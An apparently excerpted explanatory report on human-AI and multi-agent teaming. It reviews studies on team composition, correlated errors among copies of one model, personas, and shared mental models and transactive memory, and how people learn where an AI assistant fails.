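Two PhD students at the University of Newcastle instead matched an AI player's skill to that of human players in a game like Pong. Teams of two humans still did better because people were better at understanding their partner and adjusting, according to Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023). The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that all-human teams have also often beaten mixed ones in simulated drone tasks, and attributes this to stronger coordination. The agents in these games and simulations communicated poorly or not at all, so the results may not hold for language models.

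*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without AI. Expert judges rated the solutions without knowing who had produced them. The table shows average quality relative to one person without AI, in standard deviations, and the share of solutions in the top tenth of all submissions.

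| Who worked on the solution | Average quality | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two humans | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One human with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two humans with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

If the AI counts as a member, a human with AI is a team of two, and on average these teams did at least as well as two humans without AI. The AI also made up for some of the expertise that a person working alone lacked. Without AI, people working alone tended to propose technical or commercial solutions depending on their background, but with AI this difference disappeared. Once a person had AI, adding a second human hardly raised average quality.

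Two people working together with AI produced top-tenth solutions 15.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for one person with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). A nominal group, in which two people work separately with AI and the better solution is used, should do about as well. The probability that at least one of them produces a top-tenth solution is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. This assumes that their attempts are independent, which is slightly generous because AI-assisted solutions resembled one another. Someone would also have to recognise the better solution, and people with AI picked the best of their own five ideas only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI.

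The groups in this experiment also differed in more than their ratio of humans to AI. A second human brought a second specialism, and only the people with AI had an hour's training in using it. The AI was a chat tool that responded to prompts, so it barely qualifies as an agent. No group had the AI working alone, so we can't tell from the results how much the humans contributed.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* lists the ratio of humans to AI as something for future experiments to vary, and there is not yet good evidence for any particular ratio. It makes more sense to ask what a new member could do that the team can't already do, and whether the humans have enough attention left for another agent.

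### Diversity in human teams

Much of the research on human team composition examines how much of a trait members have rather than how much they vary. *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (Bell, 2007), a meta-analysis, found that in laboratory teams the mental ability of both the weakest and the strongest member was related to performance, while personality had a negligible effect. Personality mattered more in real organisations. Teams there did better when their members were on average more conscientious and more open to experience, and when even the least agreeable member was fairly agreeable. These findings do not show that teams benefit from mixing conscientious and careless people.

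In *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, Joshi and Roh analysed 39 studies of 8,757 teams in organisations. They found that diversity among members had very small direct effects on performance, but these effects doubled or tripled once they accounted for industry, occupation and type of team.

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim for diversity in 2004, based on a mathematical model. In the model, possible solutions lie on a circle, and each has a random value. Each group member follows a fixed search rule, such as checking the points 1, 4 and 9 places ahead and moving to any that is better. When one member can't find a better point, the next takes over from there. The group stops when no member can improve the solution.

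*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* recounts that diverse groups of middling problem-solvers could beat more uniform groups of top performers. The best individual performers tend to have similar search rules and get stuck in similar places. Ten members with the same rule stop where one of them would have stopped. A member with a different rule, such as checking 2, 5 and 11 places ahead, may do worse alone but can still help the group when the others are stuck.

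Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that it assumes most of what it concludes. The theorem assumes that someone in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best, and that no single problem-solver always finds the best solution. The random group is so large that it almost certainly contains every kind of problem-solver needed, so it never gets stuck. The group of "best" performers consists of copies of a single top performer, who sometimes gets stuck.

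Thompson's objection is convincing for human teams, because the ten best candidates for a job are not clones. But agents with the same model and the same instructions are nearly clones, so the theorem applies better to agents than to people. Even for agents, diversity helps only under certain conditions. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups search more widely than groups of experts when the problem has enough dead ends and there are many possible search rules. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity has mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems.

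### How much are copies of one model worth?

Suppose the designer asks five review agents to estimate what share of passengers will give up on a new layout, then averages their answers. If the agents run on the same model, they share some of their error because they have the same gaps in their training. Averaging reduces only the rest of the error, which varies randomly from one agent to the next.

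Let σ² be the variance of each agent's error and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

For m agents with independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the team is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five agents whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent agents. Adding more agents with the same correlation hardly helps, because their combined worth can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7 independent agents. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 makes the five agents worth about 2.3, more than any number of agents at 0.6.

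The formula assumes that the agents are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated and that the team takes a simple average. It also assumes that the agents' errors average out to zero over many layouts. If all five agents consistently overestimate passengers' patience, averaging will not correct this. The formula is only a rough guide when agents vote between options, and it doesn't apply when they do different parts of a job. Correlated ideas may still be one reason six agents were no more creative than three.

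When a team mixes models, the assumption most likely to fail is that the agents are equally accurate. Averaging the estimates of two agents from a good model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, leaves 80% of a single agent's error variance. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate agent from another model leaves only 65% if the correlation drops to 0.3. But if the new agent's error variance is twice as large, 96% remains, which is worse than using two agents from the good model.

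### Personas, models and information

The easiest way to make agents differ is to give them personas, as many of CrafTeam's designers did. A persona can change what a model focuses on and how it writes, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject generally made no significant difference to its accuracy, while telling it that it was a layperson or a young child generally made it less accurate. The study tested models answering alone, but a persona that doesn't improve one agent's accuracy is unlikely to improve the accuracy of a team of five.

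Personas are more useful when the aim is variety. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites work by Wan and Kalman in which giving the AI varied personalities eliminated the sameness that arises when everyone does creative work with an identically prompted AI. Greater variety doesn't make the average idea better, so it helps only if someone can pick out the good ideas.

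On questions with a right answer, personas mostly change style. In creative work they can change the range of ideas and, as Ju and Aral's experiment shows, sometimes the quality. The wheelchair-user persona may be worth having if it makes the review agent check whether passengers can reach the top row of buttons. A direct instruction to check this would probably work as well, but neither replaces asking a passenger who uses a wheelchair.

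Agents built on different models differ in more than their instructions, but they may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure is not the ρ in the formula, which also depends on how often the models are right. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The benefit of mixing the best models may therefore shrink as they improve.

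Experiments on mixed teams have given conflicting results on whether the remaining differences are useful. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that combining several answers from the best model worked better than combining one answer from each of several models. The advantage was 6.6% on a test of following instructions and 3.8% on average across tests that included knowledge, code and mathematics. Mixing models often lowered the average quality of the answers, which is the danger in the example of the two unequal agents. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that debates between agents often failed to beat a single agent, but that using different models improved the debates. Both studies tested teams without humans, using models from 2025 or earlier. A second model is probably worth trying if it is about as good as the first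 at the task.

Agents can also differ in what they know. If one research agent reads complaints and another reads sales records, each can notice problems the other cannot, even if both run on the same model. The large gain from teams in financial analysis came from this kind of division.

The team benefits only if the agents pass on what they know. *HiddenBench* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) consists of 65 problems that a team can solve only by combining facts held by different members. Ag. only teams solved 30.1% of them, while single agents given all the facts solved 80.7%. The teams tended to settle on an answer that fitted what everyone already knew, without finding out what else members knew. Stasser and Titus (1985) showed the same weakness in human groups. Having one member read all the findings is therefore safer than relying on the agents to bring them up in discussion.

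Giving agents different tools should help for the same reason as giving them different information. A review agent that can measure colour contrast will catch faults that five agents without the tool can only guess at, whatever personas they have.

### Matching an agent's personality to a person's

A single agent's personality may also suit some people better than others. Ju and Aral tested this with the 1,258 people who worked with an agent in their advertising experiment. They instructed the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, to show a high or low level of each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), choosing each level separately at random. The people answered a ten-item questionnaire about their own personality, and 1,168 other people rated the 7,266 resulting advertisements.

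The three largest effects were all drops in quality, which occurred when extraverted or neurotic people worked with a conscientious agent and when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one. Neither similarity nor contrast reliably predicted a good match. Conscientious and extraverted people wrote better text with an agent that shared that trait, but people high in openness wrote better text with a conscientious agent.

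The largest effect was a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between how the most and least extraverted people responded when the agent was conscientious. For two people half the scale apart, the difference would be about half as large.

Ju and Aral calculate that an effect of this size would change an advertisement's click-through rate by about 2.7%, multiplying 0.39 by the 7.0% increase in clicks associated with text that was one standard deviation better. The 2.7% is a projection, not a result of the field test, and it is rough because the 0.39 comes from a combined rating of text, images and how likely people were to click, while the 7.0% is for text alone.

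The paper's title also implies more than the experiment showed. Every agent had a randomly chosen personality, so the experiment did not test whether people do better with a well-matched agent than with an ordinary one. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they could not fully predict which pairings would work, and that the specific effects probably depend on the model and may not extend to other tasks. No pairing had a statistically significant effect on how people rated the teamwork, so they may not notice a bad match.

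The three worst pairings may have a simpler explanation. In the chat logs for each, the agent questioned the person slightly less and followed directions slightly more. If too much compliance was the problem, telling the review agent to object to weak layouts might help most designers, whatever their personality. That would be easier than giving each designer a personality test, but the experiment didn't try this instruction.

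## What is a shared mental model, and what does it do for human teams?

Team members who know different things can still get in one another's way if they can't predict what the others will do. For example, a surgeon makes a cut and holds out an open hand without looking up, and the nurse puts a clamp in it. The nurse knows that this cut usually causes bleeding and that this surgeon likes to clamp the vessel at once. The surgeon knows that the nurse is following the operation and will have the clamp ready. They don't need to speak because each correctly predicts what the other will do.

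Cannon-Bowers and Salas, psychologists who worked with military teams, noticed that expert teams often coordinate like this. In 1990 they suggested that members can do so because they hold similar mental models, and in 1993 they developed the idea in a chapter with Converse. A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain what is happening and predict what will happen next. Similar models should help most when a team has no time to talk.

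### Four models or two

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four models. The table follows the summary in *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) and adds examples from the operating room.

| Model | What members understand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Their tools and technology | How each clamp locks |
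| Task | Procedures, strategies and what might go wrong | Which vessel is likely to bleed |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms and patterns of interaction | The nurse counts the instruments before the surgeon closes the wound |
| Team | One another's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | The surgeon is left-handed |

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues combined the four models into two. The taskwork model covers the equipment and the task, and the teamwork model covers the members and how they interact. Many later researchers have used these two models.

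A team can share a model of its task without sharing a model of its teamwork, or the reverse. Two surgeons from different hospitals may know an operation equally well and still reach for the same instrument. A crew that has worked together for years may have an excellent teamwork model but not know how to use a new machine. Lim and Klein also suggest that some teams need further models, such as one of what their customers want. A team designing a ticket machine would surely need a model of the passengers who will use it.

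### What does "shared" mean?

Researchers use "shared" to mean held in common, as when two people share an opinion, or divided up, as when they share a pizza. They also use the word for arrangements in between.

Members' knowledge is identical if they all know the same things. For example, everyone in the operating room might know the alarm signals. Their knowledge overlaps if they share only some of it, as when the surgeon and the nurse both know the order of the steps but only the surgeon knows how to repair an artery.

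Knowledge is compatible if different beliefs lead to expectations that fit together. The nurse may believe that an open hand after a cut means "clamp", while the surgeon believes that this nurse always hands over the next instrument on the list. Their expectations match as long as the clamp is next on the list. Knowledge is divided if each member knows a different part, as when only the anaesthetist knows the drug doses.

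Team members' mental models don't have to overlap completely. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that members can know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

Complete overlap would also be wasteful. If four people can each learn 50 of a railway's ticketing rules, the team can know 200 rules by dividing them up, but only 50 if everyone learns the same ones. When the rules are divided, a member who needs one they haven't learned has to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for this combination of divided knowledge and awareness of who knows what.

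*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) lists three important aspects of transactive memory: how specialised the members are, how well they coordinate their knowledge, and whether they believe what the others tell them. Moreland and colleagues brought transactive memory into team research to explain why teams that had trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained separately.

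A team that divides knowledge among its members, as in transactive memory, still needs some common knowledge, although transactive memory and shared mental models are often presented as opposites. If two people each think the other is the expert on refunds, neither will learn the refund rules. They need to agree on who the expert is, and that agreement is part of a teamwork model.

### From ratings to networks

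Researchers usually check whether team members share a mental model by asking each one separately about the work and comparing the answers. Asking members whether they understand the work the same way reveals little, because those who misunderstand one another may not know it.

In Lim and Klein's method, researchers first choose a list of concepts or statements with help from people who know the job. Each member then rates how closely related every pair is, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). With 14 statements, each member rates 14 × 13/2 = 91 pairs. A program called Pathfinder turns each member's ratings into a network. It treats closely related concepts as a short distance apart and removes a direct link if a route through other concepts is shorter.

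Suppose a designer and a programmer want to know why passengers abandon purchases on a ticket machine. They consider four concepts: the number of screens, the size of the text, the time a purchase takes and the number of abandoned purchases. The designer rates how closely the concepts are related, giving screens and time a 7, time and abandonment a 6, and screens and abandonment a 4. Subtracting each rating from 8 gives distances of 1, 2 and 4. The route from screens to abandonment through time is 1 + 2 = 3, shorter than the direct distance of 4, so the direct link is removed. In the designer's network, extra screens are related to abandonment only through the time they take.

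The programmer gives the same ratings, except for a 6 for the pair "screens" and "abandonment". The direct distance between them is now 2, so the link stays. The table compares their networks with that of an expert who has watched hundreds of passengers use the machine.

| Link | Designer | Programmer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens and time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time and abandonment | Yes | Yes | No |
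| Screens and abandonment | No | Yes | No |
| Screens and text size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text size and time | No | No | Yes |
| Text size and abandonment | No | No | Yes |

The similarity of two networks is the number of links they have in common divided by the number of different links in the two together. If X is the number of common links and T is the total when the links in each network are counted separately, then

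similarity = X/(T − X)

The designer has three links and the programmer has four, with three in common, so their similarity is 3/(7 − 3) = 0.75. Accuracy is calculated with the same formula, but between each member and the expert. The designer scores 1/(6 − 1) = 0.20 and the programmer 1/(7 − 1) = 0.17, so the team's accuracy is the average of the two scores, about 0.18.

These two colleagues will work together smoothly and probably make the machine worse. Both will want to cut the number of screens. That means fitting more onto each one in smaller text, which the expert thinks drives passengers away. Neither is likely to object, because the other's plan looks right.

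The networks also show only that a person sees two concepts as related, not which one they think affects the other. Two members could both link screens and text size while one thinks that fewer screens mean smaller text and the other thinks the reverse.

### Do different measures agree?

Other ways of eliciting a mental model can produce quite different results. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* reports an experiment in which 96 pairs of students learned a flight-combat game and then described the same eight concepts, such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", in three ways. For paired ratings, the students rated how related the concepts were. For concept maps, they put the concepts in the order in which they would do them. For causal maps, they rated how much each concept would increase or decrease another.

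If all three methods measured how much a pair's mental models had in common, pairs that scored high on one should have scored high on the others. Scores from paired ratings and causal maps correlated at only 0.26 in the expected direction, and concept-map scores were not significantly related to either. The correlations were no stronger in 18,240 artificial pairs, which the researchers created by matching each student with everyone except their real partner.

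The question students answered mattered more than the formula used to compare their answers. Two members may therefore agree on the order of the steps without agreeing on why one step affects another. This means two studies of "shared mental models" may not be measuring the same thing, although experienced teams might give more consistent results than these students, who had only just learned the game.

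### Does the model have to be right?

Lim and Klein tested similarity and accuracy in 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army. The soldiers were conscripts, randomly assigned to teams of seven or eight, each with a leader. After ten weeks together, they rated 14 statements about taskwork and 14 about teamwork. Three experienced captains rated the same statements to provide the expert model. Three weeks later, the teams spent a day doing exercises in the jungle, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured, and assessors rated how efficiently and how well they did each task.

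| Measure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Taskwork similarity | 0.29 |
| Taskwork accuracy | 0.42 |
| Teamwork similarity | 0.21 |
| Teamwork accuracy | 0.23 |

Teams with more similar or more accurate models tended to perform better. Taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained 19% of the variation in performance after the analysis accounted for differences between the three battalions, and the two teamwork measures explained 10%. The evidence for teamwork similarity by itself is weaker than Lim and Klein's summary suggests, because its link to performance narrowly missed statistical significance once they included teamwork accuracy (p = 0.06, even with a one-tailed test).

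Lim and Klein expected similarity to help more when the model was accurate, but they found no such interaction. Similarity and accuracy had correlations above 0.5, partly because members who all match the expert must also match one another. The 71 teams therefore probably included too few that agreed closely on a bad model to establish whether such agreement is safe. In a 2005 laboratory study that Lim and Klein describe, Mathieu and colleagues did find the expected pattern for teamwork models, with teams doing best when their members shared a high-quality model.

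Even after ten weeks of living and training together, soldiers on the same team had an average similarity of only 0.20. Chance would produce about 0.12 if each soldier's network had 20 of the 91 possible links. Either the soldiers coordinated with little agreement about these statements, or the ratings were a noisy measure of what they knew. The captains did not fully agree either, with an average similarity of 0.71 for taskwork but 0.59 for teamwork, so there may be more than one good way to run a team.

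### Does agreement work through coordination?

If similar models help members predict one another, teams that have them should work together better and therefore perform better. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues tested this with 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC flight-combat simulator. The students separately rated how related concepts were, once for the task and once for the team. The researchers used a network-based algorithm to compare the partners' ratings, and also measured team process, which included coordination, cooperation and communication.

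Pairs with more similar taskwork or teamwork models had better team process, and pairs with better process performed better. Process fully mediated the effect, meaning that model similarity had no significant relationship with performance once process was accounted for. For example, agreeing that the pair should avoid enemy fire before attacking would help only by leading the two to act together.

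This fits the theory well, but "fully" is a strong word for a study of this size. With 56 pairs, even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect. The researchers also did not assign some pairs to have similar models, so pairs of quick learners may have both understood the game in the same way and coordinated well because they learned quickly.

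Lim and Klein contrast this result with their own finding of a direct relationship between similarity and performance. They suggest that soldiers under time pressure have little chance to communicate and so depend more on what they already know. But they did not measure how the soldiers coordinated. Similarity could have affected performance entirely through coordination, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

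### What does the evidence show overall?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 human teams. They counted both shared mental models and transactive memory as team cognition, and they corrected the correlations for measurement error, which tends to make relationships look weaker than they are. Team cognition had a corrected correlation of 0.38 with performance. The figure for similar or accurate mental models alone was 0.32, though people often quote 0.38 as the effect of shared mental models.

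| Kind of team cognition | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or accurate mental models | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Both together | 0.43 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variation in performance. That is useful, but most of the difference between good and bad teams comes from other factors.

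Knowing different things appears to help a team more than knowing the same things, but part of this advantage may come from how transactive memory was measured. Many of the studies used questionnaires that asked members about specialisation, credibility and coordination together, and a measure that includes coordination will naturally correlate with how well a team coordinates. The correlation with process was 0.68 for these broad questionnaires and 0.55 for measures of specialisation alone. The second figure is still high, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn that studies of the two kinds of cognition also differ in their methods, samples and settings.

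Team cognition correlated more strongly with subjective ratings of performance (0.44) than with objective measures such as the number of targets destroyed (0.31). Raters may give a team credit for looking well coordinated. However, a team has less control over how many targets it destroys, so the objective measures may understate the benefit.

The theory began with teams that must act quickly, such as combat crews. Surprisingly, similar or accurate models correlated less with performance in these action teams (0.25) than in decision-making teams (0.40) or project teams (0.52), though the figure for project teams comes from only three studies with 100 teams in total. The correlations with team process were closer to what the theory predicts, at 0.33 in action teams and 0.15 in decision-making teams. Action teams may coordinate better when their members think alike but still perform badly for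 other reasons, such as poor shooting.

In a companion analysis of 23 studies, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared ways of measuring how similar team members' mental models are. Similarity correlated with team process at 0.31 when measured with Pathfinder networks and at −0.05 when measured with questionnaires that ignored how knowledge was organised, although the results varied widely between studies. Similarity was positively related to performance whichever method was used. The Pathfinder figure comes from only three studies, with 116 teams, so it is a reason to prefer networks but not to dismiss every questionnaire.

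The larger meta-analysis also tested whether team cognition explains variation in performance that team process and cohesion do not. Process and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the flight simulator, knowledge seemed to affect performance only through process. If that were also true here, adding team cognition should have explained nothing more. But the added 6.8 percentage points include the effect of transactive memory, and if process was measured imperfectly, they would also include some of the effect that works through process.

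Most of the underlying studies were not experiments, so the direction of cause is also uncertain. Similar models can help people work together, but they can also result from working together well.

### Is team cognition in members' heads?

All of these measures start with individuals and combine their answers. In 2013 the psychologist Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed a different approach, interactive team cognition. *Team Cognition as Interaction* explains that the theory places team cognition in the interactions between members. On this view, team cognition is an activity that depends on its context, and researchers should measure it at the team level.

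A researcher who favours shared mental models would study the surgeon and the nurse by asking each of them to rate the same concepts. A researcher who favours the interactive theory would record when the nurse reaches for the clamp, how long the surgeon's hand stays empty and how quickly the pair recovers from unexpected bleeding. The second researcher could call the team's cognition good without knowing whether the two people's ratings would match.

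This approach suits teams of specialists. A similarity score falls when members know different things, even if each knows exactly what the job requires. A questionnaire also captures what people think before or after the work, but a team may have to change its plan several times during the work. Much of the Singaporean soldiers' coordination may have come from watching and responding to one another, which would help explain their low similarity scores.

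Researchers who study shared mental models can reply that interaction itself needs explaining. A visitor in the operating room sees the same open hand as the nurse but lacks the nurse's knowledge of what to put in it. Silent coordination is especially hard to explain with a theory that focuses on communication, although the theory's supporters can count watching and timing as interaction too.

The older approach also allowed for knowledge to change. Before the 2013 paper, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had quoted Kozlowski and Ilgen's view that "process begets structure, which in turn guides process". Members develop expectations by working together, and these expectations then shape how they work. The extra variation in performance that team cognition explained is also some evidence that observing interaction isn't enough, though it is limited because the studies rarely recorded interaction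 in the detail that Cooke and colleagues recommend.

The two views are hard to test against each other because each expects good teams to have both useful knowledge and good interaction. One test would be to replace the nurse with an equally well-trained stranger. If coordination suffers, that would seem to favour the interactive theory. But a supporter of shared mental models could say that the stranger lacks a teamwork model and doesn't yet know this surgeon's habits. A fairer test would be to teach the stranger those habits first, for example from recordings, and then check whether the pair still needs to practise together.

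Lindley and colleagues combine the two views, using shared mental models to describe what collaborators need to know and interaction to explain how they build and repair that knowledge. They also distinguish between people's mental models, machines' representations and compatible action, so researchers can study how a human-agent team coordinates before deciding whether an agent has a mental model.

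The disagreement mainly affects how a new human team should spend its time before the work starts. If members lack knowledge, a briefing or a day spent learning a colleague's job should help. If they know enough but respond badly to one another, they need to practise together, preferably on tasks that go wrong in different ways. The designer and the programmer who wanted fewer screens already agree and work well together, so they should first watch some passengers trying to buy tickets, to check whether fewer screens would help.

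## Can humans and agents share a mental model?

Suppose the designer and the programmer do watch passengers use the ticket machine. They notice that people give up when the text is too small, and over lunch they agree to allow more screens with less on each, but nobody tells the agents. The drafting agent's instructions still limit it to four screens, so it squeezes everything onto four. The review agent has the same limit in its instructions and approves the result.

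This team seems to lack a shared mental model, but researchers use that name for three separate things:

- what the human believes about the agent, such as the designer's assumption that the drafting agent would pick up the change
- what the agent represents about the task and the people, such as the limit of four screens
- whether their actions fit together, which here they don't

Lindley and colleagues use "understands", when applied to an agent, to mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. A designer's understanding of an agent, the agent's representation of the designer, and work that fits together can each exist without the other two. A designer may know which station names a spell-checker will wrongly reject, although the spell-checker represents nothing about the designer. An agent may have an accurate profile of a designer who has no idea how the agent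 works. And their work may fit together without either understanding the other, because the task leaves little room for misunderstanding.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) describes how a shared mental model could form. Each member's model draws on prior knowledge, the task, whoever trained or designed that member, and the other members. Working together brings the models closer until parts of them lead to the same predictions. The paper defines the shared mental model as those parts, so no member can have one alone.

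An agent's designer often fixes some of its behaviour in advance, such as the commands it accepts. The agent won't adapt on these points, so the human's expectations about them are either right or wrong, and their accuracy matters more than how similar the human's mental model is to the agent's.

Andrews and colleagues found no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team. Most AI systems of the time couldn't answer a questionnaire. A language model can now take seconds to rate the 91 pairs of concepts that the Singaporean soldiers rated, but its ratings may not predict what it will do.

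### Learning where an agent fails

A person who supervises an agent needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to study how people learn this. Players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin, which made mistakes on particular kinds of object, such as small circles. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. They had no way to judge the objects themselves, so doing well depended on learning when Marvin failed.

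If Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects, a player who always accepts its answer earns 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents. A player who knows exactly where it fails accepts the 80 correct answers, presses the button for the rest and earns 320 cents. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the player's mental model of it.

Players got closer to the best strategy as the game went on. One learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour made no difference. Players scored higher when a single simple rule described Marvin's errors, and generally lower when the objects had more features. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

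An agent built on a language model is probably harder to learn. Its mistakes rarely follow a rule as simple as "small circles", and it may handle a request correctly one day and fail at it the next.

What people have learned about an agent can also go out of date when the agent changes. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), reports the effect of an update that raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 of 150 rounds.

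Updates to the AI improved the team's results unless they introduced new kinds of error, which made the results worse even though the AI itself had improved.

The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose the update fixes all 20 of Marvin's old errors per 100 objects but adds 15 on objects it used to get right. A player who had learned the old errors perfectly still presses the button for the 20 objects Marvin now gets right, and accepts the other 80 answers, 15 of which are now wrong. The player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, down from 320. If the update had removed five of the old errors and added none, the same player would still earn 320 cents without learning anything new.

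Replacing agents freely has a hidden drawback. A designer who switches the drafting agent to a better model may get better layouts on average but no longer know which ones to check.

People can also be wrong about what an agent can do. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore. That list tells a version-control program which files to leave out, but it doesn't necessarily stop an agent from reading them, so the programmer may accidentally send sensitive data to the agent's provider.

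Falsely believing that a teammate is an AI may affect how a team performs. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), human-only teams outperformed teams with a supposed AI member, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The difference was not significant on easy tasks. People may have coordinated less well because they expected less from an AI, but the expert may also have behaved differently when posing as one.

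### What does an agent represent about its teammates?

In 2010, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen defined shared mental models in a way that treats humans and agents as interchangeable. As Andrews and colleagues summarise it, members share a model if it gives them compatible expectations, and researchers can test this by asking them the same questions about the task and the team. The test measures how similar the answers are, regardless of their accuracy. By this standard, the drafting and review agents fully share the four-screen limit.

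Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed a more detailed computational version in 2017. A robot would keep explicit records of goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs, and could use teammates' heart rates to estimate who was overloaded and needed help. They didn't build the system, but Gervits and colleagues implemented it in 2020 and reported benefits in a virtual task with humans and robots.

Andrews and colleagues object that both groups treat a shared mental model as something one member can possess. The 2017 framework has no way to compare a robot's representation of a person with what that person knows, and the 2020 experiment measured sharing only among the robots. An agent could therefore have a detailed but completely wrong model of its teammate.

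Another approach is to use inverse reinforcement learning to find the goals that best explain a person's choices. For example, if the designer keeps moving the fare to the top of the screen, a program could infer that the designer wants passengers to see the price early. Researchers mostly use the method to teach machines to imitate experts, but an agent could also use it to predict what a teammate will want.

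In the system from He, Song and colleagues (2023), people and an AI share a picture of what each can do and repeatedly negotiate who takes which task, according to Lindley and colleagues. This ties the picture to how the members actually perform, but people who join later may struggle to see what the others have learned.

Language models can also try to infer from a conversation what a teammate is thinking. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected data for testing this from 25 pairs of people. One person in each pair had a map showing a route and guided the other, who had to draw the route on a map without one. Afterwards, the participants labelled each of their 2,987 actions with what they had been thinking at the time: how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner understood, and why they took the action.

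Six models then predicted these labels from the earlier actions, the person's profile and the person's earlier labels. The table shows the accuracy of Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a 2026 model. The range covers both pairs in which the guide could see the drawing and pairs in which the guide couldn't.

| What the model predicted | For the person drawing | For the guide |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the team's goal was | 68–75% | 45–48% |
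| Whether the partner understood | 71–76% | 45–51% |
| The person's reason for acting | 55–56% | 27–30% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. In the test sessions, people labelled their partner as having understood about 65% of the time, so a program that always gave this answer would score nearly as well for the person drawing. No model correctly predicted the guide's reasons more than 33% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that guides do more planning that never appears in the conversation.

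Training helped in some cases. A small model trained on part of the data was right 81–88% of the time when predicting how the person drawing saw the team's goal, better than any of the larger models without this training. But people labelled most of their thoughts after the task and may have misremembered them. No agent took part in the collaboration, so the study tested whether a model can follow two people working together, not whether it would be a good partner.

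### Checking that the other has understood

Researchers can study whether people and agents act compatibly without settling what either represents internally. In the synthetic-teammate experiments with simulated drones, researchers counted how often team members "pushed" information by offering it unasked and how often they "pulled" it by asking. For example, the team saves time when the navigator sends the pilot the altitude limit for the next target before the pilot has to ask.

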